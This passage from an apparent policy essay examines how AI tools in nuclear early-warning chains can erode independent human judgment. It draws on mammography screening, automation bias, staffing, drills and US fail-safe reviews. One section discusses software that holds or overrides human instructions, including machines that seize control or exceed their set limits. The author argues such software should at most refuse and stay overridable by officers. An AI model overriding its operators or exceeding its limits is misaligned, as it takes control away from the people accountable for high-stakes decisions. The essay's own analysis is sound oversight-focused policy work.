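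This is strong evidence that removing a human check does not always make a system worse. If workload means the number of readings, nearly nine in ten mammograms had one reader instead of two.

However, the software determined which mammograms a second person would read. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* tested the version used in MASAI on past Norwegian mammograms. The software gave its top score to 87% of the cancers that screening had detected, so under MASAI's rule the other 13% would have had only one reader. Sorting cases in advance could also change how people judge them. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that radiologists may unconsciously shift their threshold when their list contains more cancers than usual. Early-warning analysts who saw only the alarms that software rated as serious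 might likewise become readier to believe them.

Mammography is a much easier case than nuclear warning because the feedback is frequent. Radiologists read hundreds of images a week, several women in every thousand have cancer, and most missed cancers are eventually found, so the MASAI researchers could count the mistakes of both methods. In 1979–80, American warning centres saw 147 possible threats in 18 months, none of which was an attack. At that rate, they would need about a thousand years to see as many cases as MASAI did.

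Another difference is that a screening programme can correct its software after discovering that it misses a certain kind of cancer, while a nuclear command might not survive its first serious mistake.

### Staffing, blame and drills

A tool that cuts the workload by 44% gives managers a reason to cut staff. A staffing floor would set a minimum number of people on each shift who must make their own judgment, however little work is left. It would mean paying for more staff than the workload requires, and it could encourage shirking unless each person had to record a separate view.

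The people who remain also need practice without the tool. Sánchez cites a study of doctors who looked for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. In examinations without AI, they found adenomas 28.4% of the time before they started using it routinely and 22.4% afterwards. The study only made this before-and-after comparison, so something else may have caused the drop, but it is still a good reason to have analysts work some shifts unaided.

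A minimum staffing level does little if people have to work at the machine's pace. Amoroso and colleagues describe Israel's use of targeting software in Gaza, based on reports in +972 Magazine and Local Call. One anonymous source said he spent about 20 seconds on each target the software proposed, and another said superiors judged reviewers by how many targets they produced. If these accounts are accurate, the human check was still formally in place but involved almost no real review. Amoroso and colleagues recommend systems that deliberately slow down high-stakes decisions.

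They also point out that officers who wrongly override a machine will be blamed personally, while those who follow it can blame the machine. STRATCOM's 2011 rule against withholding reports that meet the criteria adds to the pressure to follow the machine. A new rule could exempt officers from punishment if they delayed a warning for no more than a set number of minutes, gave a reason, and told the next post at once. Petrov would probably have qualified, but General Grechko would not have, because the rule would protect only delay.

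Such a rule would delay some genuine warnings, and careless officers could claim to have acted in good faith. The rule would also have to protect careers, since the regulations that shielded Captain Tilley from punishment did not keep him in his missile post. There is no good evidence on how much more often protected officers would speak up.

Unannounced false alarms could give warning officers some of the feedback they lack. As in the experiment proposed earlier, organisers would mix false alarms that fool the software with simulated attacks, but they would not tell the shift in advance.

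These drills are dangerous if their alarms are passed on as real, as happened with NORAD's test data in 1979 and the Hawaii drill in 2018. The equipment should therefore be physically unable to send the alarm onward, somebody at the next post should know about the drill, and organisers should not hold drills during a crisis. Frequent drills might also lead officers to mistake a real attack for a drill.

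Telling people about a program's limits is safer but may not be enough. Sánchez cites a trial in which wrong advice from an AI still misled doctors who had training in AI.

### Software that may hold an instruction

Software could also act as a check. In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Mirsky (2025) compares such software to a guide dog that refuses to step into the road when a car is coming. In her model, a machine has to track its standing goals, interpret the immediate instruction, infer the plan behind it, and check whether that plan conflicts with the goals. If there is a conflict, the machine can request clarification, propose an alternative, or override the instruction.

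If an officer told a warning program to transmit an alert of 200 missiles while the radars showed none, the program might hold the alert and ask for confirmation. Such a program is less suited to launch equipment, because a valid code gives it no evidence to check the order against.

Mirsky's scale extends from the guide dog's refusal to machines that take control from people or break the limits set for them. A nuclear command should let software do no more than refuse, since anything more could give it the power to start a launch. People would also need a way to override a refusal, perhaps by having two officers release the held message together. Otherwise a software fault, or an enemy who knew what triggered the hold, could block a genuine warning.

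Her paper is conceptual and reports no test. A program that held messages based on the same merged data everyone else uses would also add no independent judgment. It would catch typing errors and test tapes but might miss the most important mistake.

### Fail-safe reviews

Any of these arrangements can decay as equipment and staff change. In March 2020, Sam Nunn, a former US senator and co-founder of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), proposed that nuclear-armed states examine their own safeguards, according to the European Leadership Network's *Global nuclear fail safe meeting summaries and related documents*. NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* describes fail-safe reviews as comprehensive, independent and periodic, and meant to make nuclear systems as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The article argues that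 AI weakens assumptions behind past reviews, including that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately.

Each state can review its own forces without a treaty. NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* reports workshops on the idea with officials and experts from China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan. But according to Berghofer's *Guarding the unthinkable* (2025), only the United States is known to have carried out comprehensive reviews, and it has done two.

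The first ran from 1990 to 1992 under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador. It used outside experts, took account of dissenting views, and had red teams, groups assigned to find flaws in a plan. NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026) finds compelling evidence that the review led the Navy to put coded control devices on its missile submarines. The committee also studied devices that could destroy a missile after launch, which would add a checkpoint where none exists now. Little public information exists on what became of that idea.

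Congress ordered the second review in December 2021. It covered the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons, of NC3, and of the systems for warning and attack assessment, according to NTI's *Failsafe Review* (2022). That scope includes the part of the chain AI is most likely to change. The review ended in 2024. NTI says Congress has received a briefing on it, although Berghofer assumed in October 2025 that it had not. The findings are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers asked how many independent judgments a warning still receives.

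A future review could count the independent human judgments in a command chain before and after a new tool is installed. The reviewers would list every post that handles a warning, note whether the person there can question, delay or stop it, and trace that person's evidence back to its source. The result for an invented chain might look like this.

| Post | Evidence before | Evidence after | Still a separate judgment? |
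|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite analyst | Infrared data | Infrared data with the program's score | Only if recorded first |
| Radar crew | Radar data | Radar data | Yes |
| Fusion cell | Both, plus intelligence | The program's merged rating | No |
| Duty officer | The cell's report and direct sensor data | The program's merged rating | No |

The organisation chart would show four posts both times.

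Tests could measure how many independent officers a chain is equivalent to. If each officer passes a share *p* of false alarms and the whole chain passes a share *J*, the number is log *J* / log *p*. Three independent officers who each pass 10% of false alarms together pass 0.1%, which gives 3. The three officers who shared a program passed 5.9% each and 2.6% together, which gives about 1.3. The reviewers could refuse to approve a tool that pushed the number below an agreed minimum, although they would need many test alarms to measure it.

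They would also have to repeat the count when the software changed, because nobody could know without checking whether an update was an improvement. In the Norwegian study, a newer version did better, giving the top score to 93.5% of the detected cancers, up from 87%. The rule about when to use two readers would have stayed the same, but the update would have changed which women got a second reader.

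### Deterrence and predelegation

Critics can reply that the always/never problem applies here too, because more checks weaken deterrence and a leader who fears that an order will not get through might predelegate launch authority to subordinates.

The mandate of the first American review, as quoted by NTI, covered both protection against unauthorised use and "timely, reliable execution when authorized". A review that counted independent checkpoints could likewise record how many genuine warnings got through and how long they took.

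Most of these designs add little delay. Teams with separate sensors can work in parallel, and minimum staffing levels and protection from blame take no time in themselves. Reviewing objections and holding messages do take time, but both steps could be dropped once several independent sensors had confirmed nuclear explosions, because that would largely rule out a false alarm.

The objection is strongest for a country that relies on vulnerable land-based missiles and would have little warning of an attack. It may have to choose between a serious check on false alarms and the ability to launch on warning. A country with submarines that can survive an attack has much less to lose by waiting.

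There is only limited historical support for the fear of predelegation. Eisenhower's instructions and the Soviet Perimeter system were both meant for cases where the leader was dead or cut off, not for cases where analysts took too long to assess a warning. Better protection for leaders and their communications would therefore probably discourage predelegation more than removing checks on warnings would.

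A leader is more likely to look for a way around checks on a launch order than checks on an attack warning, because a launch crew that could stop an order would take authority away from the leader, while an analyst who doubts a warning does not.
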